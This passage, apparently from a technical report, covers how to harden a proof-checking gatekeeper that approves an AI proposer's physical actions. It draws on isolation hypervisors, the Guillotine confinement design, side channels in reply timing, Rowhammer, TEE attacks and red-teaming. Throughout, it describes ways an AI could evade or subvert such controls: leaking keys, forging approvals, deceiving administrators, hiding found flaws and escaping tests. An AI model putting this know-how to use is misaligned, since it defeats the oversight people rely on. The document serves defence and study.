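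According to the seL4 Foundation, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of use. People have found defects in every kind of unverified code around it. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) fixed three such security flaws. Two affected verified configurations because they were in cache maintenance and in switching between programs, which the proofs assume work correctly. The third, in unverified virtualisation code for Intel-compatible processors, could let an attacker take control of the kernel. The next release followed an audit of code outside the proofs, in which Anthropic reported a number of the problems.

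The cache flaw could crash the whole system, but only a program with certain permissions over memory could trigger it. Two standard tools for building seL4 systems with a fixed set of components never grant those permissions. A gatekeeper's components rarely change, so it can use a fixed design and avoid flaws that depend on a more flexible one.

### Amazon's verified isolation layer

seL4 is mostly for specialised devices, while many gatekeepers will run in a rented data centre. In December 2025, Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced that Amazon had verified a component that keeps virtual machines apart. According to InfoQ (2026), customers could use it from June 2026, on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor.

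Amazon's existing hypervisor, Nitro, handles device drivers and business rules as well as isolation, which made it too complicated to verify as a whole. Engineers moved the isolation into a small separate program, the Nitro Isolation Engine, written in a restricted form of Rust. The rest of the hypervisor still creates and schedules virtual machines, but it can no longer directly access their contents. It must send the engine a request for any operation on them, and the engine checks each request before performing it.

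Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* reports 330,000 lines of model and proof in Isabelle/HOL, up from the 260,000 Mulligan gave. The program itself is meant to be small enough for people to audit.

The proof expresses confidentiality as noninterference. If the proposer can't tell apart two copies of the gatekeeper's machine that differ only in the signing key, noninterference requires that it still can't after any step the machine takes. A step that put a 1 somewhere visible for one key and a 0 for the other would reveal something about the key to the proposer. The theorem exempts information that a virtual machine releases on purpose, which would include a gatekeeper's verdict.

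Amazon's two descriptions of the proof's scope differ. Mulligan wrote that the proof of correct behaviour covered all operations. Saidi later wrote in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the verification covers only the core requests for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and listed the Rust compiler and the hardware among the assumptions. The narrower description is safer to rely on, and outsiders will be able to judge it better if Amazon carries out its plan to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

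Other researchers had verified a hypervisor before Amazon. Columbia Engineering (2021) described SeKVM, a hypervisor with a security proof, as the first verified system for cloud computing. Amazon's stronger claim is that it put a verified hypervisor into a commercial cloud.

The four properties that Amazon lists do not include availability. The unverified part of Nitro still handles scheduling, so a flaw there could stop the gatekeeper's virtual machine even if it didn't let an attacker read or alter the machine. If a missing response is treated as a refusal, stopping the gatekeeper does less harm than reading or altering it would.

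### Guillotine, a cage for the AI model

A hypervisor can confine the proposer instead of shielding the gatekeeper. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes one for AI models that might be malicious and might study the hypervisor to find a way to escape.

On an ordinary processor, the hypervisor and its guests take turns on the same cores and leave traces in the same caches. Guillotine runs them on separate cores. Model cores run only the AI model, and hypervisor cores have their own memory, which is not wired to the model cores. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, run it one instruction at a time, read and change its memory, or cut its power. It also prevents the model from creating new executable code.

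The model can't operate any device directly. It writes a request in a shared area of memory and signals a hypervisor core, which examines the request and decides whether to carry it out. The core limits the rate of these signals so the model can't overwhelm it. A gatekeeper would fit naturally here, since examining the request could mean checking a proof.

Outside the chip, a control console moves the system between six levels of isolation. At the first two, the model runs normally or with restricted inputs and outputs. At the third, it loses all contact with the outside but stays powered so that people can examine it. The fourth cuts the power and disconnects the cables, and the fifth damages the cables so that they have to be replaced. The sixth destroys the equipment, for instance by fire or flooding.

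Seven administrators control the console. Three of them can tighten the isolation, but relaxing it requires five, so a model that has deceived four administrators still can't get itself released. The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange regular signals, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them or if the hypervisor fails one of its internal checks.

Mickens and colleagues proposed the Guillotine design in a workshop paper. They report no prototype, measurements or attempts to break it, and it would need new processors. They recommend proving the hypervisor software correct and cite seL4 as evidence that this is possible. The design also depends heavily on a detector for model misbehavior, which they leave largely unspecified even though it is part of the trusted computing base. A gatekeeper avoids part of this problem because a proof check has an exact criterion,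 but only for actions that somebody has specified.

Builders can get some of Guillotine's benefits today by running the proposer and the gatekeeper on two separate ordinary computers, which share no cores, caches or memory. The gatekeeper's computer can't inspect the proposer's memory, but it doesn't need to if it only checks certificates.

### How much a verdict gives away

Even a perfectly isolated gatekeeper has to reply, and each reply gives the proposer some information. A reply that can take *N* distinguishable forms carries at most log₂ *N* bits, so a yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit.

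The timing of a reply can carry far more information than the verdict itself. If replies arrive within ten seconds and the proposer can time them to the millisecond, there are 10,000 distinguishable times. Since log₂ 10,000 is about 13.3, timing adds about 13 bits to the verdict's one bit.

Suppose a hostile file has taken over the checker and is leaking a 256-bit secret key through the replies.

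| What the proposer can observe | Possible replies | Most bits per reply | Replies needed for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 2 | 1 | 256 |
| Verdict, with one of eight reasons for a refusal | 9 | 3.2 | 81 |
| Verdict, with the number of the first bad line out of 1,000 | 1,001 | 10.0 | 26 |
| Verdict, with the time to the millisecond over ten seconds | 20,000 | 14.3 | 18 |

At one request a minute, the key could leak in as little as 18 minutes if the timing of replies can carry information, or a little over four hours if it can't. Accidental leaks are usually much slower. But four hours is still short, so limiting the replies is no substitute for keeping the key where the checker can't read it.

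Replying at a fixed time removes the extra 13 bits. The gatekeeper always replies at exactly ten seconds and must stop any check that is unfinished by then, because leftover work could delay the next reply. A separate device that only holds the verdict and releases it on schedule is a good way to do this, because a hostile file that takes over the checker still can't change the schedule.

Random delays are a poor substitute. If they vary by about 100 milliseconds, a proposer that can submit the same certificate 10,000 times can average the response times and reduce the uncertainty to about one millisecond. At one request a minute, this takes a week.

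If the valve is already open at 0.3 during the fixed ten-second delay, the pressure in the tank rises by another 0.3 bar before the new approval takes effect. A tank that starts at 8.0 bar would then reach 8.3 + 1.8 = 10.1 bar, so an opening of 0.3 would no longer be safe. The specification therefore has to include the delay, which lowers the largest opening with a valid proof from 0.33 to 0.28.

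The proposer can also find some secrets one bit at a time. Suppose the gatekeeper has an undisclosed limit on certificate length, somewhere up to a million lines. The proposer can find the limit in 20 attempts by padding a valid proof and halving the range with each submission. Operators should choose limits that still work when the proposer knows them.

### Choosing what a refusal reveals

Detailed error messages help an honest proposer repair its proofs, but they also help one searching for flaws in the gatekeeper, and the gatekeeper cannot distinguish the two.

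How much the gatekeeper should reveal depends mainly on what the proposer could find out by itself. If the proposer can run its own copy of the checker, as it usually can with Lean, it already has the kernel's error messages. Withholding them hurts honest users and has almost no benefit. The proposer should then debug on its own machine, and the gatekeeper can answer only yes or no.

Some parts of the gatekeeper may be secret, such as the stored unsafe actions, an unannounced extra checker, or the rules that trigger an alarm. Refusals from these parts should look like any other refusal. If the gatekeeper reports "proof invalid" for one kind and "refused" for the other, a proposer that knows its proof is valid can tell when it has hit a secret test.

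Giving feedback is harder when the operators have isolated the checker from the proposer, because detailed replies would give away much of what the isolation protects. A reasonable compromise is to write the full message to a log that only people can read, and let them release help when a proof that looks honest keeps failing. This is slow, and somebody could be persuaded to release too much. If a gatekeeper receives thousands of requests a day, its operators will probably have to accept more wrong refusals or allow a few fixed reasons, such as "file too large" and "wrong version", that reveal nothing about the proof.

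### Clean starts, limits and silence as refusal

Starting every check from a fresh environment stops one certificate from affecting the next, for example by damaging memory that the checker later reuses.

The simplest method is to start a new virtual machine from a read-only image for each certificate and delete it afterwards. Enclaves suit this because they have no permanent storage (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). The memory also has to be wiped before anything else uses it. Amazon's isolation engine does this for virtual machines, and the engine's confidentiality proof covers the wiping. A gatekeeper has to keep some data between certificates, such as which serial numbers it has used, but it can store this in a separate program that never reads the proposer's files.

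Something outside the checker should enforce its memory and time limits, since a checker that has crashed or been taken over by an attacker may not stop itself. The gatekeeper also needs a limit on waiting requests. If several proposers share it, each should have its own queue, so that one can't block the others by submitting huge certificates.

Every crash, timeout and garbled answer from the gatekeeper should count as a refusal. The safest way to do this is to make approval the only message that has any effect. The Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves* explains that the machine that started an enclave receives a notification when the enclave stops, whether it crashed or finished normally. A program that took this notification to mean "check complete, no objection" would approve an action whenever a checker running in the enclave crashed.

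When a certificate crashes a checker, the proposer should receive the same response as for any other refusal, at the same fixed time. The operators should be alerted immediately, because the crash reveals a bug that an attacker may be able to use to make the checker wrongly accept a certificate.

### Making sure nothing moves without an approval

These protections fail if the proposer can reach the valve by another route. Anderson's first requirement, that the check always be invoked, applies to the wiring as well as the software. The only cable to the valve's motor should come from a controller that accepts only signed approvals. Remote maintenance connections and test modes need the same restriction, because the proposer could use them too.

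The controller also has to keep the tank safe when the gatekeeper doesn't respond. Suppose the controller opens the valve to 0.3 at 8.0 bar and the gatekeeper then fails. If the valve stays where it is, the pressure passes 10 bar after 67 seconds and reaches 11.6 bar after two minutes, even though every approval was correct. So each approval should expire after its 60 seconds, and a spring should shut the valve unless the controller holds it open. The pressure then stops rising at 9.8 bar, whether the gatekeeper has refused the next request, crashed or lost power.

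## Protecting the hardware the gatekeeper runs on

A proof that a checker is correct assumes that memory keeps its contents and that the processor behaves as its manual describes, as seL4's proofs do. Either assumption can fail, by accident or through an attack, because memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge and processors have design mistakes and manufacturing defects.

Accidental hardware faults are more common than Anderson supposed in 1972. In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported in *Cores that don't count* (2021) that a few cores in every several thousand machines typically miscalculate without warning.

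An attacker can also exploit a fault without controlling it precisely. In *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (2003), Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel studied Java, which relies for security on checking a program's types before running it. They wrote a program that passed the check but could exploit almost any flipped bit in its memory, then heated the memory chips with a lamp to cause errors. A single flipped bit let the program take over about 70% of the time. They warned that proof-carrying code has the same weakness. A gatekeeper that approves software therefore depends on reliable memory both during and after the check.

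### What a proposer can reach through software

A Rowhammer attack changes memory that the attacker has no permission to write. Memory cells sit in rows, and repeatedly reading one row drains charge from the rows beside it until some of their bits flip. A program needs no special permission to do this because it reads only its own memory.

Speculative execution can leak secrets. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions it will need and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, and another program can detect them by timing its own reads. Researchers disclosed the best-known attacks of this kind, Spectre and Meltdown, in January 2018. A proposer that obtains the gatekeeper's signing key through such a leak can forge approvals, even though the leak itself can't alter a verdict.

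A processor that gets too little voltage or becomes too hot can miscalculate. Someone usually has to be on site to cause this, but some processors let software adjust their voltage. In 2019, the Plundervolt attack used such a control to corrupt calculations in a protected area of Intel processors. The attack needed administrator privileges, and Intel released updates that disable the control. Administrators may also be able to change a processor's microcode, the internal instructions that determine how it interprets programs. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists a flaw Google found in 2025 that let attackers load malicious microcode on AMD machines.

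Someone who can open the computer can attach equipment to the connections between its processor and memory. A proposer can't do this through software alone, so it would have to persuade or pay a technician, or control a robot in the building.

| Failure | Effect on the gatekeeper | Can the proposer cause it through software alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | Changed bits in the specification, the checker or the verdict | Yes, if its code runs on a machine that shares memory chips with the gatekeeper |
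| Speculative execution leak | Stolen secrets, such as the signing key | Yes, if its code shares a processor with the gatekeeper |
| Voltage or heat fault | Wrong calculations or changed bits | Sometimes, with administrator privileges and a processor that allows it |
| Equipment attached to the memory | Stolen secrets or changed memory | No, it needs a person or a machine on site |

### Rowhammer on current memory

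Memory makers build a defence called target row refresh into their chips. It tracks heavily used rows and restores the charge in their neighbours early. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), the trackers typically have room for only 4 to 28 rows in each bank (a section of the chip), and researchers have found access patterns that get past them.

DDR5, the current generation of memory for PCs and servers, had seemed more resistant until *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) reported bit flips on all 15 DDR5 devices tested. The researchers also took full control of a computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* identifies the computer as a desktop with a recent AMD processor and SK Hynix memory, and says work on other hardware continues.

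Tripling the refresh rate stopped the attack on the test machines, according to The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025), but nobody can update the memory chips already in use. Counting every access to every row is a sounder fix. The industry has approved a standard for this, called PRAC, but Google said that existing DDR5 systems lacked it, so it is worth asking for PRAC when buying a computer for the gatekeeper.

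Servers also have error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores check bits alongside the data. In the usual scheme, any two valid bit patterns differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the memory can correct it because the result is still closer to the right pattern than to any other valid one. If two bits flip, the result is as close to some wrong patterns as to the right one, so the memory can only report an error. If three bits flip, the result can be one bit away from a wrong pattern, and the memory may then change the data to match that pattern.

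Error-correcting memory works well against stray faults but less well against an attacker. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that two bit flips were often enough to cause a wrong correction on some Intel servers with DDR4 memory. They changed a public key in a server's memory, and the server then accepted messages that the original key had not signed. The tank's valve controller checks a signature on every approval, so if a proposer could run code on the controller, a similar attack might let a forged approval open the valve.

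Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models, have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) reported eight bit flips on Nvidia's RTX A6000 after 30 hours on each memory bank tested, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reported about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000 with error correction (ECC) off, roughly 7,000 times the earlier rate.

Nvidia had advised turning ECC on. With it on, Lin and colleagues still caused an average of one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000, and each error disabled the GPU until it was reset. They also showed that an unprivileged program could gain full control of the system, partly because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detecting an error, during which a program could use the corrupted data. They told Nvidia in April 2026, and Nvidia planned a security notice for 25 August.

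These results count against putting the checker on the same machine as the language model, as Ammann would like to do for speed. Running the checker on the main processor would not protect it, because earlier GPU attacks gave attackers control of the whole machine. The attacker must be able to run its own programs on the GPU, which many AI agents can do but a model that only writes text can't. All four GPUs in the 2026 tests were also workstation models. Tests in 2025 found no bit flips on the A100, a data-centre model with a different kind of memory, but they found only eight on the A6000.

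Given the 10-millisecond gap, the gatekeeper can briefly hold each verdict until any report of a memory error has had time to arrive, and refuse the action if there is one. A gatekeeper that already replies at a fixed time can include this wait without adding delay.

### Physical attacks on trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected part of a computer that is meant to keep a program's memory secret even from the machine's administrator. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. A TEE can also provide remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which program it started. The hardware's maker vouches for the signing key. An operator who rents a distant machine could use the signed statement to confirm that the machine is running the right checker.

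In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks on TEEs that each place a small circuit board between the processor and the memory.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Products affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 memory | The key that signs attestations |
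| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Nvidia's attestation, on servers with DDR5 memory | Attestation keys and other private keys |

The low cost surprised people who had relied on physical attacks being expensive. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) compare their equipment, which included second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons, with an earlier estimate of $170,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) adds that the attack takes three minutes and also requires compromising the operating system's kernel. Maintenance staff could carry out the Battering RAM attack without leaving a trace, according to KU Leuven, where part of the team behind it works.

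All three attacks exploit the way these servers encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeats. Intel's earlier chips for PCs had stronger protection, but it covered at most 512 megabytes. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that stronger protection so it could cover as much as a terabyte, and an update can't change the encryption hardware in chips already sold.

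The stolen attestation keys matter most for a gatekeeper. With a key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted, Chuang and colleagues could sign reports for programs that had no protection. They could also present an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. An operator could therefore receive a report that showed no problems even though somebody had replaced the gatekeeper.

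The chipmakers consider these attacks outside what their products promise to stop. Intel said it did not plan to register WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and noted that an integrity mode on its newer Xeon processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel kept this position after TEE.fail, which affects fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, according to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD planned no mitigations, according to its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), which credits Battering RAM's researchers, and its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Nvidia was reportedly preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

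The makers' position has some merit, because they designed server TEEs for guarded data centres. But many customers bought TEEs to avoid having to trust whoever runs the building. A gatekeeper's operators should assume that a TEE adds little protection against anyone who can open the machine.

Other attacks on TEEs need no physical access. Tom's Hardware reported that AMD released firmware updates in April 2026 for Fabricked, a flaw that let a malicious cloud host read protected memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research in which the host traced which parts of memory an Intel TDX machine was using. AMD advises writing code whose timing and memory use don't depend on secrets. A proposer that took over the host could use such attacks, so the host's software still needs protection.

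### Separate machines, repeated checks and sealed enclosures

Of the defences, a dedicated computer for the gatekeeper gives the most protection for its cost. If the proposer can't run code on that computer, it can't repeatedly read its memory or time its cache. The certificate still influences which parts of memory the checker reads, and data from outside can sometimes flip bits in memory. In 2018 researchers did this by sending traffic over a fast network that gave remote machines direct access to memory. Nobody appears to have done it through a proof checker, and time limits on each check, error-correcting memory and a simple connection should make it very difficult.

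Lockstep processors, common in cars, guard against faults inside the processor. Two cores run the same instructions, and a circuit compares their outputs continuously. If one core miscalculates, the outputs differ and the system stops. The comparison doesn't help if both cores read the same corrupted memory or share a design mistake.

Repeating the check on two computers with different processor designs covers those cases too. If a random fault turns a refusal into an acceptance once in a million checks, a proposer that submits a bad certificate every minute would succeed after about two years on average. If both computers must accept and their faults are independent, the average rises to about two million years. A gatekeeper that already requires several checkers to agree can get much of this benefit by running each checker on its own machine.

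Attestation remains useful if the operators know which machine they are dealing with. After TEE.fail, some services began to verify that the hardware was in a secure location, or to accept only particular processors from an approved list. A gatekeeper's operators can easily do the latter by recording its processor's identity when they install it and accepting no other. Even a genuine attestation shows only which program started. That program may contain a soundness bug, or a bit may flip after it starts.

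Operators can use a tamper-responding enclosure to protect against physical access. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, has four security levels. For a typical enclosed device, Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering, such as a broken seal. Level 3 also requires the device to erase its keys if somebody opens a cover. Level 4 requires it to detect attempts to get through the enclosure from any direction, and to protect itself against abnormal voltage and temperature.

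It is better to run the checker inside the same enclosure as the signing key. Enclosing only the key prevents its theft, but the device will still sign whatever a corrupted checker outside sends it. IBM has sold programmable devices certified at the highest level since the late 1990s, and the tank's short certificates might well fit on one. The certification doesn't cover mistakes in the checker that the operators install. False alarms are the other drawback, because a device that erases its key can't approve anything until people replace it, though for the tank this only means a shut valve.

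### Coding the verdict so that one flipped bit is harmless

A gatekeeper might store its verdict as 1 for "accept" and 0 for "refuse". Flipping that one bit would turn a refusal into an acceptance, even if the checker had been fully proved correct.

Now suppose "accept" is a fixed pattern of 64 bits, "refuse" is the same pattern with every bit reversed, and every other value also means "refuse". A fault would have to flip all 64 bits to turn the refuse pattern into an acceptance. A fault that randomizes all 64 bits has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, of producing the accept pattern. The accept pattern shouldn't be all zeros or all ones, because a faulty chip can easily produce either.

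The code adds almost no overhead, and it errs on the safe side. A single flipped bit turns an "accept" into a refusal, which blocks a good action for a minute.

But the code protects only the stored verdict. Before storing it, the program has to test whether the proof was valid, and the processor may hold the result in a single bit. A fault at that moment can make the program store a well-formed "accept" for an invalid proof. Programmers can reduce this risk by building the accept pattern in pieces. Each stage of checking, such as comparing the statement or checking the axioms, adds its piece only if it succeeds, so a fault that skips a stage leaves the pattern incomplete. A fault within a stage can still add a piece wrongly, which is a reason to repeat the whole check on another computer.

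Data other than the verdict needs protection too. In the tank's specification, the limit of 10 bar is 1010 in binary, and flipping one bit makes it 1110, or 14. With the limit at 14 bar, even a fully open valve has a valid proof at a starting pressure of 8.0 bar. The gatekeeper should compare the specification's hash with the signed hash immediately before and after each check.

The approved action is just as vulnerable to bit flips. The controller receives a valve opening of 0.3 as the number 300. Flipping a single bit can add 512, which changes the opening to 0.812 and raises the tank pressure to about 12.9 bar. The signature on the approval reveals changes made before the controller verifies it, but not changes made afterwards. To catch those, the controller can store the number with a copy in which every bit is inverted, and compare the two just before moving the valve. A fault would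 then go undetected only if it flipped the same bits in both.

### Provably compliant hardware

Several groups want hardware that is much harder to subvert. Tegmark and Omohundro propose "provably compliant hardware", which would check a formal specification before any physical action. Such a GPU could not run a program without the required proof.

Some of the necessary components exist, including chips that erase their keys when they detect tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro also point to Intel's SGX, which the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks have since broken. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that other components don't exist yet, and they list open problems that include a formal account of tamper detection, sensors whose readings can be proven valid, and ways to inspect a finished chip for hidden flaws. One such flaw is a backdoor that uses a hidden capacitor, which charges a little each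 time a program uses a rare instruction.

The main objection is that a proof about hardware covers only a model of the physics, and attackers look for effects that the model leaves out. A designer in 2000 could have proved a memory chip correct and still produced one vulnerable to Rowhammer. Tegmark and Omohundro propose measuring how far the model can differ from the real device and using that to derive firm limits on the device's behaviour. They also want the wider system to survive the loss of any one device. This is a sensible research goal, but nobody knows how to bound an undiscovered effect, so their aim of proving that a device detects "every physically possible attack" seems out of reach for now.

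### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne, and Ammann and Dalrymple from ARIA's programme, proposes adding a second processor to AI chips to monitor how the chip is used and enforce agreed rules. These rules could, for example, limit the size of a training run or require a safety check before a model runs. The chip and the second processor would both sit inside a tamper-responding enclosure.

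Secure processors, attestation and tamper-responding enclosures all exist separately, but a device that combines them is still a proposal. One engineering problem is keeping the enclosure free of gaps that a probe could enter while letting out the heat from a chip that can use about a kilowatt.

Nvidia objects to built-in controls in general. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) quotes the company's statement that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". An attacker who gained control of such a mechanism could shut down or misuse many chips at once. The designers reply that the whole system would be open source, so owners could see what it does. This would address the concern about secrecy, but whoever can update the rules would still have a dangerous power. A gatekeeper's operators could largely avoid this problem by controlling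 the updates themselves.

### CHERI memory protection

CHERI, which the University of Cambridge and SRI International began developing in 2010, changes how a processor handles pointers, the values a program uses to find its data. Each pointer includes the limits of the memory it can be used to access, and the processor blocks any access outside them. A hidden tag marks genuine pointers, and ordinary instructions can't forge the tag.

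A CHERI processor would have contained the buffer overflow that testers found in the code beneath lean-zip. It would have stopped the program at the end of the buffer, and a gatekeeper would have counted the crash as a refusal.

Arm has built a prototype CHERI processor and board called Morello, and researchers have a machine-checked proof that no program can gain more access than its design allows. Other companies offer CHERI designs for small embedded processors. No mainstream server processor has CHERI yet.

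Moving existing software to CHERI takes little rewriting, contrary to the usual objection. Robert Watson, Ben Laurie and Alex Richardson tested this in 2021 on about six million lines of desktop software, and had to change only about 0.026% of the lines. A gatekeeper has far less code than a desktop, so rewriting shouldn't be an obstacle. A more serious limit is that CHERI relies on memory that keeps its contents. If Rowhammer flips a bit inside a valid pointer, the tag may still mark the altered pointer as valid. CHERI also does nothing about errors in the kernel's logic.

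### Verified processors

A verified processor has a machine-checked proof that its circuit design carries out instructions as the manual describes. The CakeML project, whose compiler Candle uses, built a small verified processor called Silver and ran it on a reprogrammable chip. *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019) connects Silver's proof to the compiler's, so one theorem covers everything from the source program to the circuit design.

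*Integration Verification across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (2021), by Andres Erbsen, Samuel Gruetter and colleagues at MIT, takes a similar approach to a light bulb that people switch on and off over a network, a device that resembles the tank's controller. Their proof covers the processor, the compiler and the control program, and shows that the device acts only as its specification allows, whatever messages arrive.

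Both systems work, but their processors are far simpler and slower than server processors. Chip makers have verified parts of their commercial processors, especially the arithmetic, since the Pentium's division error. A proof for a complete modern server processor is still a long way off.

Processors this slow may be unsuitable for a gatekeeper that checks proofs with millions of lines, but the tank's gatekeeper has most of a minute to check a few lines of arithmetic, so a slow processor could be enough. The proof covers only the circuit design. The factory might add a hidden capacitor, and a verified circuit miscalculates like any other if its voltage drops. To guard against these physical faults, the gatekeeper's operators would still need an enclosure, a steady power supply and a second computer of a different design.

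## Testing the protection and responding when a flaw is found

Even if a gatekeeper's builders prove its kernel correct and run it on its own machine, they may still leave a flaw that allows tampering. They need to look for such flaws before the proposer does, and to keep looking after installation, because the checker, its libraries and the AI systems that might attack it all change.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

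The most basic test is a collection of bad proofs that the checker must refuse. Breitner's public site, the Lean Kernel Arena, runs many checkers on the same tests. It opened in January 2026 and had five checkers by late February, according to Breitner. By 28 November it had 36 checkers and 277 tests, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress*. The tests are 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid proofs, and 30 corner cases with no required answer.

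| Checker | 97 invalid proofs | 150 valid proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel, version 4.35.0 | Refused all | Accepted all |
| nanoda | Refused all | Accepted 148, declined 2 |
| lean4lean | Refused all | Accepted 143, wrongly refused 7 |
| con-leche and con-ron, the verified kernels | Refused 94, declined 3 | Accepted 144, declined 6 |
| vow-lean-kernel | Refused 84, declined 11, wrongly accepted 2 | Accepted 116, declined 33, wrongly refused 1 |
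| nanoclo-fortran | Refused 91, wrongly accepted 6 | Accepted 148, declined 2 |

Nine of the 36 checkers wrongly accept at least one invalid proof. Six of them accept the same invalid proof, which involves nested data types. One of those six, metalean-fast, also accepts the test for the flaw behind the false Collatz disproof, four months after Lean's developers repaired the official kernel. A checker's description doesn't reliably predict its results. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes that program as "sound-by-construction" on what it accepts, but the program accepts two invalid proofs.

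The site ranks checkers first by wrong acceptances and then by wrong refusals, which is the right order for a gatekeeper. It counts a crash as a declined test, so when one invalid proof crashes a checker called sokonanoda, the crash has little effect on its ranking. A gatekeeper's operators should still investigate any such crash, since an attacker might be able to turn it into a wrong acceptance.

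A checker can also reject a bad proof for the wrong reason. Lean Kernel Arena can't distinguish nanoda's rejections from its other failures, according to the site's *Checker "nanoda"*, and a program that failed on every file would score 97 out of 97 on the invalid proofs. Testing with valid proofs as well guards against this, especially when a valid and an invalid file are nearly identical, as in several of the site's pairs. The largest valid test is all of Mathlib, at 112.1 million lines, according to the site's *Test "mathlib"*.

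Anyone can download the tests, and authors use them to improve their checkers, so a perfect score is weaker evidence of how a checker handles inputs its author has never seen. Operators should therefore keep some bad proofs private. They should also record the date and version of every result, because checkers and tests keep changing. Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds* warns that scores are comparable only within one round.

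In January, Rute suggested adding tests for Comparator, including attempts to change files on the disk. Breitner chose to limit the site to checkers that read export files. That keeps the results easy to interpret, but it leaves most of a gatekeeper untested. A gatekeeper's own tests should cover the whole path from the submitted file to the valve. They could check that the valve stays shut when the gatekeeper receives a proof with an altered definition, a proof with an extra axiom, a request that gives two openings, or an expired approval.

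### Fuzzing, rewards and AI attackers

Fuzzing a complete gatekeeper is easy when the testers know which actions are unsafe. With the tank at 8.0 bar, an opening of 0.5 has no valid certificate. A fuzzer can request that opening millions of times with different certificates, and any approval reveals a flaw. It should start from a valid certificate for 0.3 and change it a little at a time, because the file reader would reject almost all random files immediately. It should also spend much of its time on code that nobody has proved correct. The fuzzers described on kirancodes.me found their memory fault in such code.

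None of this tests whether the specification's model matches the real system. One way to test that is an open contest. Robinson's *Break the Formal Semantics* invites people to find programs for which a mathematical model of Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, disagrees with the real compiler and the machine that runs its output. Entrants score a point for each distinct confirmed disagreement. The contest separates cases where the model rejects a program that the compiler accepts from cases where the model gives a wrong answer. In a gatekeeper, the first kind of disagreement would usually reduce output, while the second could let a dangerous action through.

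Rewards can attract people who would not otherwise look for flaws, and can persuade others to report flaws they would otherwise have used. Breitner offered a drink to anyone who found a hole in a small kernel he had written, because each hole would reveal a missing test. A gatekeeper's operators should offer larger rewards, and only for flaws reported in private. Kumar published his Collatz disproof three days before anyone reported the bug to Lean's developers, so anyone could have copied the method in the meantime.

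Operators can also have AI systems attack the gatekeeper and reward successful attacks with processor time. Several systems start with equal amounts. One that gets the checker to accept a proof of False, or finds a new crash, receives more time for its next search, so the most productive methods get the most time. Scoring is easy because a program can confirm that the checker accepted the proof.

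These attackers should work on a copy of the gatekeeper with no network connection, partly because agents under test have escaped from such exercises before. The proposer must not see their results. Neither the proposer nor a copy of it should be the only attacker, since it could hide a flaw it found. The operators should delete any model they have trained specially for this work, or guard it as closely as the signing key, because it is skilled at defeating the gatekeeper.

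### What a clean test result proves

Suppose 300 independent attacks have all failed. If each attack had probability *p* of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.01, so the testers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such attacks succeed.

An attack success rate just under 1% would still be disastrous, because 1,000 further attacks would produce about ten successes. The chance of none succeeding would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 failed attacks aren't enough to show that.

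| Failed attacks so far | 95% upper bound on success per attack | Chance of a success in 1,000 more attacks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99.996% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

As the last row suggests, testers need about 300*m* failed attacks to rule out a more than 1% chance that any of *m* future attacks will succeed. The tank's proposer can make 525,600 requests a year, so covering one year would take about 158 million failed attacks. A fuzzer can run that many, but most of its attacks are much cruder than a capable proposer's.

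The calculation also assumes that the attacks are independent. If the 300 attacks were 30 ideas with ten small variations each, they might count as only about 30 independent attacks, and the upper bound would rise to about 10%.

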